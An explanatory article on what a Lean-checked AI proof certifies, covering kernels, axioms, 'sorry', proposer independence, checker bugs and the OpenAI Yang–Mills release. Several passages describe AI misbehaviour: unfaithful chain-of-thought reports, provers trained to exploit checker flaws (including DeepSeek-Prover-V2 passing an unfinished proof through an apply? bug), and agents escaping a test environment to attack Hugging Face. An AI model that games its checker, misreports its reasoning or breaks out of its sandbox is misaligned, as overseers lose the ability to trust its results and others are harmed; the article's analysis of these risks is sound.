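# What a Machine-Checked AI Proof Certifies, and What It Leaves Open About the AI's Reasoning and Goals

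## Formal proofs, checkers and the reasoning an AI reports

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Each step applies one rule from a fixed list, and the program can confirm that the rule applies without any judgment about mathematics. Ordinary proofs in journals and textbooks leave many steps to the reader. For example, an author writes "by a standard argument", and a referee decides whether a competent colleague could fill the gap.

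People write such proofs in software called a proof assistant. Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, is a common choice for AI work, partly because of Mathlib, the library its users maintain. Mathlib held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026, according to *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026).

AI systems now write formal proofs too. Language models make mistakes and can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning, but a proof from one of them may still deserve great confidence because a separate program has checked it. The check supports confidence in the theorem, but it does not show whether the system's account of its reasoning was true or what the system was aiming at.

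### A theorem taken apart

Lean treats proving as a kind of programming. Every formal statement is a type, in the same sense that "whole number" and "text" are types in programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that a number with some property exists is a pair consisting of the number, called the witness, and a proof that it has the property. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the claimed type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number.

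The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even serves as a worked example in Lean's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the project's online textbook. In a slightly different style from the textbook's, it reads:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
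  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The `def` line defines a natural number n as even if there exists (∃) some k with n = 2 * k. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` is the type of propositions. Everything from `theorem` to `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two numbers, m and n, and two hypotheses, `hm` (m is even) and `hn` (n is even). The claim that m + n is even comes after the colon.

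The lines below `by` are the proof script. Its commands, called tactics, are instructions for building a proof, and after each one Lean displays the goal, which is what remains to be proved. The two `obtain` lines unpack the hypotheses. Since m is even, some number doubles to m; the script calls that number a and labels the equation m = 2 * a as `ha`. It does the same for n with b and `hb`. The `refine` line gives a + b as the witness that m + n is even and leaves a gap, `?_`, for the proof. The goal is now m + n = 2 * (a + b). The `rw` (for "rewrite") line replaces m with 2 * a and n with 2 * b, then multiplies out the right-hand side using `Nat.mul_add`, a library theorem stating that x * (y + z) = x * y + x * z. Both sides are now 2 * a + 2 * b, so Lean closes the goal.

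None of this script reaches the final check. As Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, a component named the elaborator translates what users write into a much simpler core language, and in doing so it runs the tactics and assembles a proof object. For the theorem above the object looks like this in outline:

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn fun b hb =>
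      Exists.intro (a + b) e
```

Here e abbreviates the proof of the equation m + n = 2 * (a + b), which `rw` builds from `ha`, `hb` and `Nat.mul_add`. The whole object is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof object establishes a formal statement. In the example, it unfolds the definition of `IsEven` and confirms that `hm` is a proof that some number exists, as `Exists.elim` requires. It then confirms that the rest of the argument works for an arbitrary `a`, assuming nothing about `a` except `ha`. For `Exists.intro (a + b) e`, it works out the type of `e` and compares it with `m + n = 2 * (a + b)`. Finally, it compares the type of the whole object with the formal statement.

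A common mistake is to write "m = 2a and n = 2a, so m + n = 4a, which is even". The conclusion is true, but the argument covers only the case where m and n are the same number. In Lean, the witness for n has its own name and its own fact, `hb`. Nothing in the context has the type n = 2 * a, so no object built from that argument can have the required type. The kernel would also reject an object that used a * b as the witness, or one that proved a different theorem, such as the evenness of 2 + 4. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of the documentation for a small teaching prover, explains that a session with no goals left on the screen still fails the last check if its proof object contains a hole or proves an easier formula.

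The De Bruijn criterion in that title, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is the principle that a small program, open to independent inspection, should be able to check any formal proof. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count. Everything else, including tactics and automated search, can be large and full of errors, because each tactic only produces an object for the kernel to check. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, the property that a checker never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. Rocq's *Core language* describes the same division of labour in another widely used proof assistant. A 2026 audit of Lambda Lab, a sister project of Peano Lab, showed the value of this division. Four defects together had let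 the interactive builder report success on a formula that it had not proved. The system had relied on the builder's own report, and the repair was to add a separate final check.

The kernel needs only the proof object, so anyone can rerun the check, on another machine or with another checker, without trusting whoever produced the proof. A proof object that can be checked this way is a certificate. Freer and Subramanian take the word from cryptography, where a prover gives a verifier evidence that is easy to check and hard to fake. A certificate does not record how it was produced. In one of their examples, three scripts in different styles prove that "p and q" implies "q and p", and all three produce the same proof object.

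### Axioms and the word `sorry`

The kernel accepts a proof relative to axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets one treat different objects as equal when a chosen relation links them. For example, one can construct the integers this way from pairs of natural numbers. Choice produces an element of any type that has one, without specifying which.

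Users can declare further axioms, and no program can tell in general whether a new one is safe. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives an extreme example, in which someone declares the proposition `False`, which by design has no proof, as an axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in one line. The kernel accepts this proof, as its rules require, because anything follows from a false assumption. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For `even_add_even`, the list should contain nothing beyond the standard three.

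`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing piece of proof. Mathematicians use it constantly to outline a long argument and fill in the parts later, but Mathlib's *Control flow* groups it with the tactics that should not appear in a finished proof. If one replaces the `rw` line above with `sorry`, the file still compiles, with a warning. This is because `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can serve as a proof of anything, so the kernel receives a complete proof object and accepts it.

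A `sorry` in one lemma also affects every theorem built on it, where it is harder to notice. According to the guide to validating proofs in Lean's manual, the blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a proved theorem appear even when the theorem depends on an earlier result that relies on `sorry`. The theorem's axiom list does reveal the problem, because it includes `sorryAx`.

### The loop of an AI prover

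An AI prover searches for proofs and submits candidates to the kernel. A language model receives a formal statement and writes a candidate script, or only the next tactic, and Lean runs it. If a tactic fails, there is no complete proof object to check, and Lean returns an error message with the goal at which the script stopped. If the script runs without errors, the kernel checks the proof object and accepts or rejects it. After a failure, the model uses the error message to write another candidate.

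Suppose a model working on the even-number theorem proposes a * b as the witness. The `rw` line then stops at 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a * b), because the right-hand side contains no sum to multiply out. That equation is false when a and b are both 1, which the model can discover by trying small numbers. It then proposes a + b, the script runs to the end, and the certificate contains no record of the wrong guess.

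A proof checker's verdict is unambiguous, which is rare in informal mathematics, but a rejection shows only that this candidate is not a proof. Freer and Subramanian point out that a proof may exist even if a search does not find it, so repeated failures do not refute the statement. Their notes also describe tools that give AI agents what a human user of Lean has, including goal displays, error messages, search through Mathlib and a way to try several tactics at once. In one such package, an agent has finished when the kernel accepts the proof, no `sorry` remains, and the list of axioms is clean.

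Developers also use the checker's verdict in training. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 human contestants solved. A companion geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score reached silver-medal level. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reported that the team converted some 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. While working on a single hard problem, AlphaProof also generates and solves millions of similar ones to learn a strategy for it.

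Full formality slows a prover down. Eom Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the newspaper that AlphaProof has to prove from scratch any known theorem that Lean's library lacks. Gemini Deep Think, the general reasoning model DeepMind entered for the 2025 Olympiad, cites known theorems as a mathematician would. It solved five of the six problems.

### Four things that people call the proof

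When such a system reports a proof, "proof" can mean four different things, and much confusion about AI mathematics comes from mixing them up.

One is the computation inside the model, the arithmetic on an enormous array of numbers that turns an input into an output. This computation produced the candidate proof. It is not written in any language, and researchers can interpret only parts of it.

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. For the even-number theorem, it might read: "Try some cases. 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 8 = 14. Each number is twice something, so add the somethings." This text is easy to read and looks like a record of the model's thinking. The model generates it word by word, like the rest of its output.

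A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose for other people to follow, such as "Let m = 2a and n = 2b. Then m + n = 2(a + b), which is even." The formal proof object is the term in Lean's core language that the outline above abbreviates. It is the only one of the four that the kernel checks.

Any of the last three can exist without the others. Deep Think's Olympiad solutions came with no Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. It came as roughly 17 million lines of Lean in place of a traditional proof.

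### Three questions under one name

People ask whether an AI's mathematics is "faithful" and may mean any of three things, each a comparison between a different pair of items.

Reasoning is faithful if the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the output. Suppose a model writes that it tried small cases and noticed a pattern, when it actually recalled the proof from a textbook in its training data. The proof is correct and the written reasoning is sensible, but it is unfaithful because it describes a discovery that did not take place.

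Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means the same as the theorem in words. If `IsEven n` were defined as "there exists k with n = k", every number would count as even. A theorem proved with that definition would still check, but it would not be about even numbers. Freer and Subramanian call the danger of such a mismatch specification risk and list it among the things no kernel can detect.

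A formal statement can match a problem's published wording and still miss the problem mathematicians care about. On 30 November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that the AI prover Aristotle had solved problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof took the system about six hours, and a proof checker confirmed it. But Erdős had posed the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out a hypothesis. Without that hypothesis, the result follows easily from a known one, as Terence Tao explained in Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben*. Aristotle had proved this easier version.

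Proof correspondence is the question of whether the checked formal proof follows the same argument as the written proof. A paper might prove the even-number theorem by noting that even numbers end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and that any two of those digits add up to a number that ends in one of them, but come with the Lean file above, which doesn't involve digits. The file establishes the theorem but doesn't support the argument about digits, which readers must check themselves. This kind of mismatch arose in 2026 over an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

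Whether an AI proved the intended statement, whether its paper matches the Lean file, and whether it reported its reasoning honestly are independent questions. A model can report its reasoning honestly and still prove the wrong statement, and even a perfect match between the paper and the Lean file doesn't show how the model found the argument.

### Judging the process or the outcome

People who train and oversee AI systems distinguish process-based from outcome-based supervision. In process-based supervision, they examine the steps a system took to reach its result, and reward or correct those steps. In outcome-based supervision, they judge only the result, like a teacher who checks a pupil's final answer but not the working.

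Training a prover on the kernel's verdicts is outcome-based, even though the kernel checks every inference. Those inferences are part of the certificate, which is the result. The kernel does not check the search that produced the certificate, including abandoned attempts and anything the model wrote to itself. To supervise the process, overseers would have to examine other evidence, such as the commands the system ran during the search or its chain of thought.

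A proof certificate can be graded whether or not it reflects how the AI found the proof. Grading a chain of thought, however, is process-based supervision only to the extent that the text faithfully describes the AI's computation. Where it doesn't, the overseer is just grading another output.

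## Why a valid proof does not depend on what produced it

Process independence is the principle that a sound check establishes the conclusion whatever process produced the proof. It lets an overseer grade a certificate without asking where it came from. Mathematicians assume something similar when they accept a theorem from a stranger, but an informal proof has gaps, and a referee who passes over one is partly trusting that the author could fill it. A formal proof has no such gaps, so we can state the argument for process independence exactly and identify its assumptions.

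### The argument, premise by premise

Let S be a formal statement, such as the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The argument runs as follows:

1. The object that the kernel accepted is a derivation of S from a fixed list of axioms by a fixed list of rules.
2. Whether an object is a derivation of S depends only on the object, S, the axioms and the rules. The object's history makes no difference.
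3. The axioms are true, and the rules lead from true statements only to true statements.
4. Therefore S is true, whoever or whatever wrote the derivation.

A derivation of S is a finite list of statements ending in S, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Lean's proof objects hold the same information in a nested form. The kernel checks whether something is a derivation by comparing each step with the rules.

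The kernel's check uses no information about who or what produced the proof. Suppose a student works out the proof object for the even-number theorem, a language model reproduces the same object from its training data, and a program that strings symbols together at random eventually generates it too. The kernel receives the same input each time, so it must return the same result. Whether an object is a derivation doesn't depend on its history, just as 17 is prime regardless of who wrote it down. Many other properties do depend on history. A banknote is counterfeit if the wrong people printed it, however perfect the copy, and a theorem is a new discovery only if nobody proved it before.

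If the axioms are true, a derivation of S shows that S is true. Suppose the derivation contained a false line, and take the earliest one. It cannot be an axiom, because the axioms are true. It cannot follow by a rule from earlier lines either, because those lines are all true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. So every line is true, including the last line, S. A reader who doubts one of the axioms, as some mathematicians doubt the axiom of choice, still learns from the check that S follows from the axioms.

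It follows that the prover's reliability adds no evidence for S once the check is done. Suppose one prover's candidates are correct nine times in ten and another's once in a thousand. Which prover wrote a candidate matters a great deal before the check, but once a sound check has accepted it, the candidate supports S equally well whichever prover wrote it. Let D be the fact that the object is a derivation of S, and let E be anything one might learn about its author. Then, granting the axioms and rules, P(S | D and E) = P(S | D) = 1, so D "screens off" E from S. Reliability still affects how long the search takes and how many candidates fail along the way.

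S is also true even if the model wrote a misleading chain of thought or was trying to deceive its users about something else. Paul Christiano considered the extreme case, proofs from a hostile AI, in a 2010 post. But the corollary covers only S. If the prover also claims that the theorem is new, or that it found the proof unaided, its honesty still matters for those claims. The corollary also requires D to be true. If the checker has a bug, a prover that searches for anything the checker accepts may find it, so what produced the proof matters again.

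### Why a "yes" is right and a "no" may be wrong

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, turn part of this argument into a theorem about AI systems that search and check. They describe such a system as a loop in which a statistical proposer, such as a language model, offers candidates and a deductive verifier, such as Lean's kernel, checks each one. The only condition on the check is that a program can always decide, in finitely many steps, whether a given candidate solves a given problem.

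Let R(x, w) mean that candidate w passes the check for problem x. In proving, x is a formal statement and w is a proposed proof. The proposer is a function π, and π(x, k) is the k-th candidate it generates for x. The loop tries at most b(x) candidates for x, where b is the budget function. It returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes and "no" if all of them fail. In the even-number example, the candidate with a * b as its witness failed and the one with a + b passed, so the loop stopped and returned "yes".

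Their proposition, which they call Proposer Independence, has four parts. In plain words:

- **(a)** With a budget, the loop always finishes. Without one, it may run forever.
- **(b)** If the loop answers "yes", the problem has a solution, and the candidate that passed is the evidence.
- **(c)** If no procedure can sort all problems correctly into those with a solution and those without, then the loop with a budget answers "no" on infinitely many problems that do have one.
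- **(d)** If the proposer would eventually offer every possible candidate, the loop without a budget finds a solution whenever there is one, and otherwise runs forever.

Part (b) establishes process independence. Its proof is almost immediate, because the loop answers "yes" only when some candidate has passed the check, and the problem by definition has a solution if some candidate passes. The proof uses no property of the proposer, so it would also hold if the proposer were a person, a random process or an oracle that no computer could imitate.

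The "no" is different because the loop gives it after running out of candidates, and a run of failures looks the same whether no proof exists or the next candidate would have been one. Kang and Kim show that, however good the model is, the loop wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many provable statements. If there were only finitely many such errors, a new procedure could answer "yes" to every statement on a list of them and otherwise repeat the loop's answer. This procedure would sort every statement correctly into provable and unprovable, which Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can do, at least for the formal systems that mathematicians use, which include basic arithmetic.

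This argument requires only that the proposer be a computable function that always returns something. It therefore applies equally to a program that lists all strings in alphabetical order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. It also covers provers that learn from the kernel's error messages during a search, since the check is itself a computation and the proposer can include its results. A better model changes the order of the candidates, and so how many provable statements the loop reaches within its budget. Kang and Kim take the name Proposer Independence from this limit in part (c), although part (b) is what lets a reader disregard the prover.

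OpenAI's catalogue of mathematical manuscripts, published in October 2026, shows both kinds of answer. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly four thousand problems, and the catalogue listed 719 manuscripts on 9 October. Many have Lean files, and part (b) applies to those. Others have none, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some unformalised results could have errors. A short proof may still exist for a problem where the model produced nothing.

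A trustworthy negative answer needs its own proof. If a search finds a derivation of "not S", then S is false, provided the axioms are true, but this is a "yes" to the question of whether "not S" has a proof. To show that S has no proof in a given system, mathematicians typically argue in a stronger system.

### Fixing the rules before the question

Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" in a formal system when a derivation of it in that system is available. They require the system to be consistent and to be fixed before the statement is chosen.

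Without the second condition, anyone could provide assurance for any claim. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. In a system that includes this conjecture as an axiom, it has a one-line proof in which every step is correct. But there is no reason to accept that the axiom is true, because it was added only to get that result. Someone who chose the axioms before the question came up cannot have tailored them to the answer. In Lean, a proof that declares its own axiom in effect changes the system after the fact, so users check which axioms a theorem depends on.

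Fixing the system early does not make its axioms true, and if they are inconsistent, the system proves every statement. Even in a consistent system, a "yes" from the loop shows only that S has a proof in that system. Concluding that S is true takes a further step. For one large class of theorems, consistency alone justifies that step. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, belongs to this class because a single number could refute it. Suppose a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic proved the conjecture, but the conjecture were false. Then some even number greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and a finite calculation would confirm this. The system could reproduce that calculation as a proof, so it would prove both the conjecture and its negation, which contradicts its consistency.

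Statements of the Goldbach type, which logicians call Π1, have the form "for all numbers, a checkable property holds". Theorems of other forms require the stronger assumption that the system proves only true statements. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some unproved assumption always remains. But that assumption is the same for every theorem in the system, and logicians have studied it for a century, whereas a reader who trusts unchecked proofs takes a new risk with each one.

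The other half of Kang and Kim's title concerns Σ1 statements, which have the form "there is a number with a checkable property". "S has a proof" is a Σ1 statement, and a single proof settles it. "This program is safe" is a Π1 statement. It means that no input leads to a violation, so passing any number of tests doesn't prove it. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered. In Kang and Kim's account, those agents ran the same kind of loop as the prover behind the October manuscripts, and each working exploit settled a Σ1 statement as reliably as a checked proof does.

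A program can have a proof of safety too. The usual method is to find a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that excludes a violation. A checked proof of this kind would hold whoever wrote it, but only for a mathematical model of the program. No proof can settle whether the physical machines behave like the model. Theorems about numbers have no such gap, so process independence is easiest to establish in mathematics. Kang and Kim also set apart claims that a system has learned from data. If a system estimates the chance of rain tomorrow, no kernel can compare its estimate with the true probability, so a reader has to ask how the system arrived at it.

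Their definition makes assurance all or nothing, so it cannot express how confident one should be after a check by a program that may have a bug. They discuss the possibility of such a bug separately, as one of the risks that remain after a proof. They also say that their note rests on known results.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the idea of separating a result from its origin since at least the 1930s, but Kang and Kim cite none of the older texts on it.

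The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the separation its best-known names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). How someone arrives at an idea belongs to the context of discovery, and the argument that supports the idea belongs to the context of justification. One of his examples was the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. He considered the separation already clear for deductive problems and wanted to extend it to induction, where scientists infer theories from facts. He had no mechanical way to judge a justification, so human readers still had to do it.

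Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath project, which began in Eindhoven in the late 1960s, used a computer to do that work. In 1977 L. S. van Benthem Jutting finished translating all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath's language. The de Bruijn criterion requires the checker to be small, so that a sceptic who distrusts it can read it or write another one.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the idea to programs in general in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Proving a whole program correct is hard, and testing it on some inputs doesn't show that it is correct on the others. They proposed checking the program's answer on the one input the user cares about, with a checker that assumes nothing about how the program works and may run it on other inputs. One of their examples is graph isomorphism, deciding whether two networks are the same apart from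 the labels on their nodes. If the program's answer is that networks G and H are the same, the checker runs it on more inputs to find a matching of the nodes, which the checker can verify directly.

If the program answers that they differ, the checker picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels, and queries the program on whether the result is the same network as G. A program that is right about G and H, and about networks generally, will always answer correctly. If G and H are the same, their shuffled copies look alike, so the program can only guess and has a one-half chance of being caught in each round. A wrong answer therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty rounds. This gives the checker good evidence for a "no" from an untrusted program. It does not conflict with Kang and Kim's part (c), because a computer can always settle graph isomorphism by trying every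 matching, whereas no procedure settles provability.

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies proof checking to programs from unknown producers, where a wrong verdict could let harmful software run. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running anything. The receiver needs no signature and no third party to vouch for the producer. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the receiver rejects the package, or the proof still shows that the altered program obeys the policy and running it does no harm by that standard. The producer has to find the proof, while the receiver has the easier task of checking it. The receiver also writes the policy,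 because a producer could choose one that permits everything. Kang and Kim's demand for a system fixed in advance has the same purpose.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues brought this into everyday software with *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Some of the motivation came from LEDA, a library of algorithms co-developed by Kurt Mehlhorn. An early version of its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines gave the wrong answer for some networks, and a bare "no" gave users nothing to check. A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with every answer. Asked whether a network's nodes can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour, it returns a short witness either way, such a colouring for "yes" or a closed loop with an odd number of nodes for "no". The odd loop rules out a colouring because the colours would have to alternate around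 it, which would give the last node the same colour as the first. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues also wanted users to understand why the witness proves the answer, which is easy for an odd loop. With a Lean proof object of a million lines, users can understand only why the checking procedure works.

### Readers who have not run the check

Someone who knows that a proof is a valid derivation can accept its conclusion without considering what produced it. Most people who hear of an AI proof know only that somebody reported a successful check, so they are still relying on testimony.

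In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems in mathematics and the theory of computation that had been open for at least ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the release included a 249-page collection of manuscripts and Lean certificates for all ten. The repository lists zero uses of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI for that count, because they can download the files, compile them and inspect the axioms themselves.

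Publication still helps the reader who does neither. Someone can report that a program accepted a file without being a good enough mathematician to judge a difficult proof. False reports are also easy to catch, because anyone with the files and enough computer time can repeat the check. When OpenAI posted its Navier–Stokes proof in September with a public Lean repository, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the formalisation the most important part because it removed the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine likewise reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. Most of those mathematicians presumably did not run the check themselves, but trusted that a colleague had and would have complained if it failed.

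People also affect the argument by choosing its premises, which include the axioms and the definitions in S. The axioms of Lean's standard mathematics have the advantage that thousands of people have used them for purposes unrelated to any AI company. If a prover writes its own definitions, its competence and intentions affect what S means, but not whether S follows. Kang and Kim give the example of a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in OpenAI's October catalogue, whose formalisation OpenAI's own records listed as unreviewed. The kernel verifies that the formal statement holds, but only people who read the definitions can confirm that the function in the file is the one number theorists study.

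### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a major theorem without making its proof public, which brought back the questions that a certificate makes unnecessary. The theorem concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part.

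*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the announcement's timeline. OpenAI's models produced a prose proof on 9 September, and the company finished a Lean formalisation on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. A certificate therefore existed by then, but nobody outside could run it. OpenAI had given the material to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists chaired by David Gross. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reported that the committee was keeping the 1,147-page prose proof private and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

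If the Lean proof was valid, it was already valid on 16 October, by the argument above. But outsiders had no access to it and the claim rested on testimony, so it was reasonable that public discussion turned to the people involved and to calls for publication. One commenter on the Columbia blog criticised a recent invitation-only workshop on AI and particle theory. The blog's author wrote that Arthur Jaffe was the only committee member with expertise in rigorous constructions of this kind, and he suspected that the announcement was deliberately vague about what OpenAI had proved. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

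Meanwhile, the committee was checking things that no kernel can check. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean file matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formalisation agreed with the prose proof. The Lean code came out on 10 November, although Lausson (2026) pointed out in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens* that part of the proof was still missing from the release. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the code ran to around a million lines and that the committee was satisfied. The prose proof stayed private, and the committee's members did "not claim to fully understand" it.

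After the code was published, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, disputed the Lean proof's relevance to the prize rather than its validity. The official problem description excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about what the limit is like. The blog author thought OpenAI had proved only weak existence. He also noted that within hours of the release other groups had begun using AI agents to derive explanatory documents from the code, so the committee's hold on the prose no longer kept outsiders from studying the argument.

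On 25 November the committee ended the hold. In their fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues released all their remaining OpenAI material, including the prose proof, and defended the earlier delay. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI had first offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but that theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on.

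These findings are a fair argument for expert review, but a weaker one for secrecy, since experts could have done the same review in public. Douglas and colleagues compared their hold to the few days that the preprint server arXiv takes to screen submissions. A commenter under *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the blog's response to the release, objected that arXiv does not announce a paper's title and abstract while holding back the paper. The committee has said it will not delay releases again before physicists have openly discussed a policy.

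As of late November, anyone can run the check on the pure Yang–Mills theorem. People still dispute whether that theorem amounts to the existence half of the prize problem. OpenAI's announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee released its material on those claims as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew of.

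## Whether the checker can be trusted when an AI searches for anything it accepts

A machine-checked proof can be trusted regardless of how the AI produced it only if the checker is sound. The kernel that does the checking is a program, and programs have bugs, which an AI may find if it searches long enough.

### What acceptance is worth if the checker can err

Suppose a prover spends a fixed amount of effort on a formal statement S. Let p be the probability, before the search, that S is true. Let g be the chance that the search ends in an accepted proof if S is true, and b the chance that it does so if S is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

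P(true given accepted) = pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

The numerator is the probability that S is true and the kernel accepts a proof of it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that S is false and the kernel accepts a "proof" of it.

If b is zero, the fraction equals 1 for any p and g above zero. This is process independence in the language of probability. If b is above zero, all three numbers matter. With g = 0.01, the formula gives:

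| | b = 0.000001 | b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | about 0.9999 | about 0.91 |
| p = 0.01 | about 0.99 | about 0.09 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real prover. The worst one comes from a case where 1,000 of 100,000 statements are true. The prover gets accepted proofs for 10 of the true statements and 99 of the 99,000 false ones, so only 10 of its 109 accepted proofs are for true statements. A low p is realistic for a model that works through a long list of speculative conjectures.

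The prover's search affects trust only through b, because if b is zero, the length and methods of the search don't change the result. Suppose S is false and each candidate has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a flaw in the checker. A prover that tries a thousand candidates then has a b of about 0.000001, and one that tries a million has a b of about 0.001, so both columns of the table could describe the same checker. More search would also raise g, but perhaps not by much if S is a hard theorem.

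Real provers use error messages to choose which candidate proofs to try next. If S is false, no valid proof exists, so the only accepted proof this search can find is one that exploits a flaw in the checker. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it reinforces whatever the checker accepted, whether or not the proof is valid. A single flaw also tends to work for every statement, because most soundness bugs allow a proof of `False`, from which anything follows. A prover that has learned to use one could "prove" both S and its negation.

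A checker's good record with human users is weak evidence about b for an AI. Mathematicians used Lean for years without running into the flaws found in 2026, but they weren't trying to get invalid proofs accepted.

### Faults around the kernel and inside it

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to count: the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the procedure for running the check. In 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing Lean proofs, exploited a bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem to finish the current goal. The bug let an unfinished proof pass as finished. It was in the software around the kernel, and inspecting the finished proof object and its axioms catches failures of this kind.

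Faults inside the kernel are more serious because axiom inspection does not reveal them. The Lean Language Reference's 2026 release notes for *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2*, *Lean 4.33.1* and *Lean 4.34.0* describe five, each of which could lead to a proof of `False`. Two independent checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, shared some of the faults. One fault also affected Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest sources.

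| Fixed in | Who found it | Kind of fault | Independent checkers | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | A program running in the same process could trick the kernel | Not stated | Unaffected |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Missing check on some type definitions | lean4lean shared it; nanoda did not, but had an unrelated flaw | Affected |
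| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Whether two terms counted as equal could depend on earlier queries | nanoda caught the known exploits | Not stated |
| 4.33.1 | Selsam, with internal models | The kernel treated a malformed term as harmless | nanoda shared it; lean4lean probably did not | Not stated |
| 4.33.1 | Selsam, with internal models | Memory corruption in the runtime, the software that Lean programs run on | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected | Not stated |

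Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, included the same three August fixes and added further defensive checks. According to its release notes, all three flaws can be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to someone who compiles only their own work.

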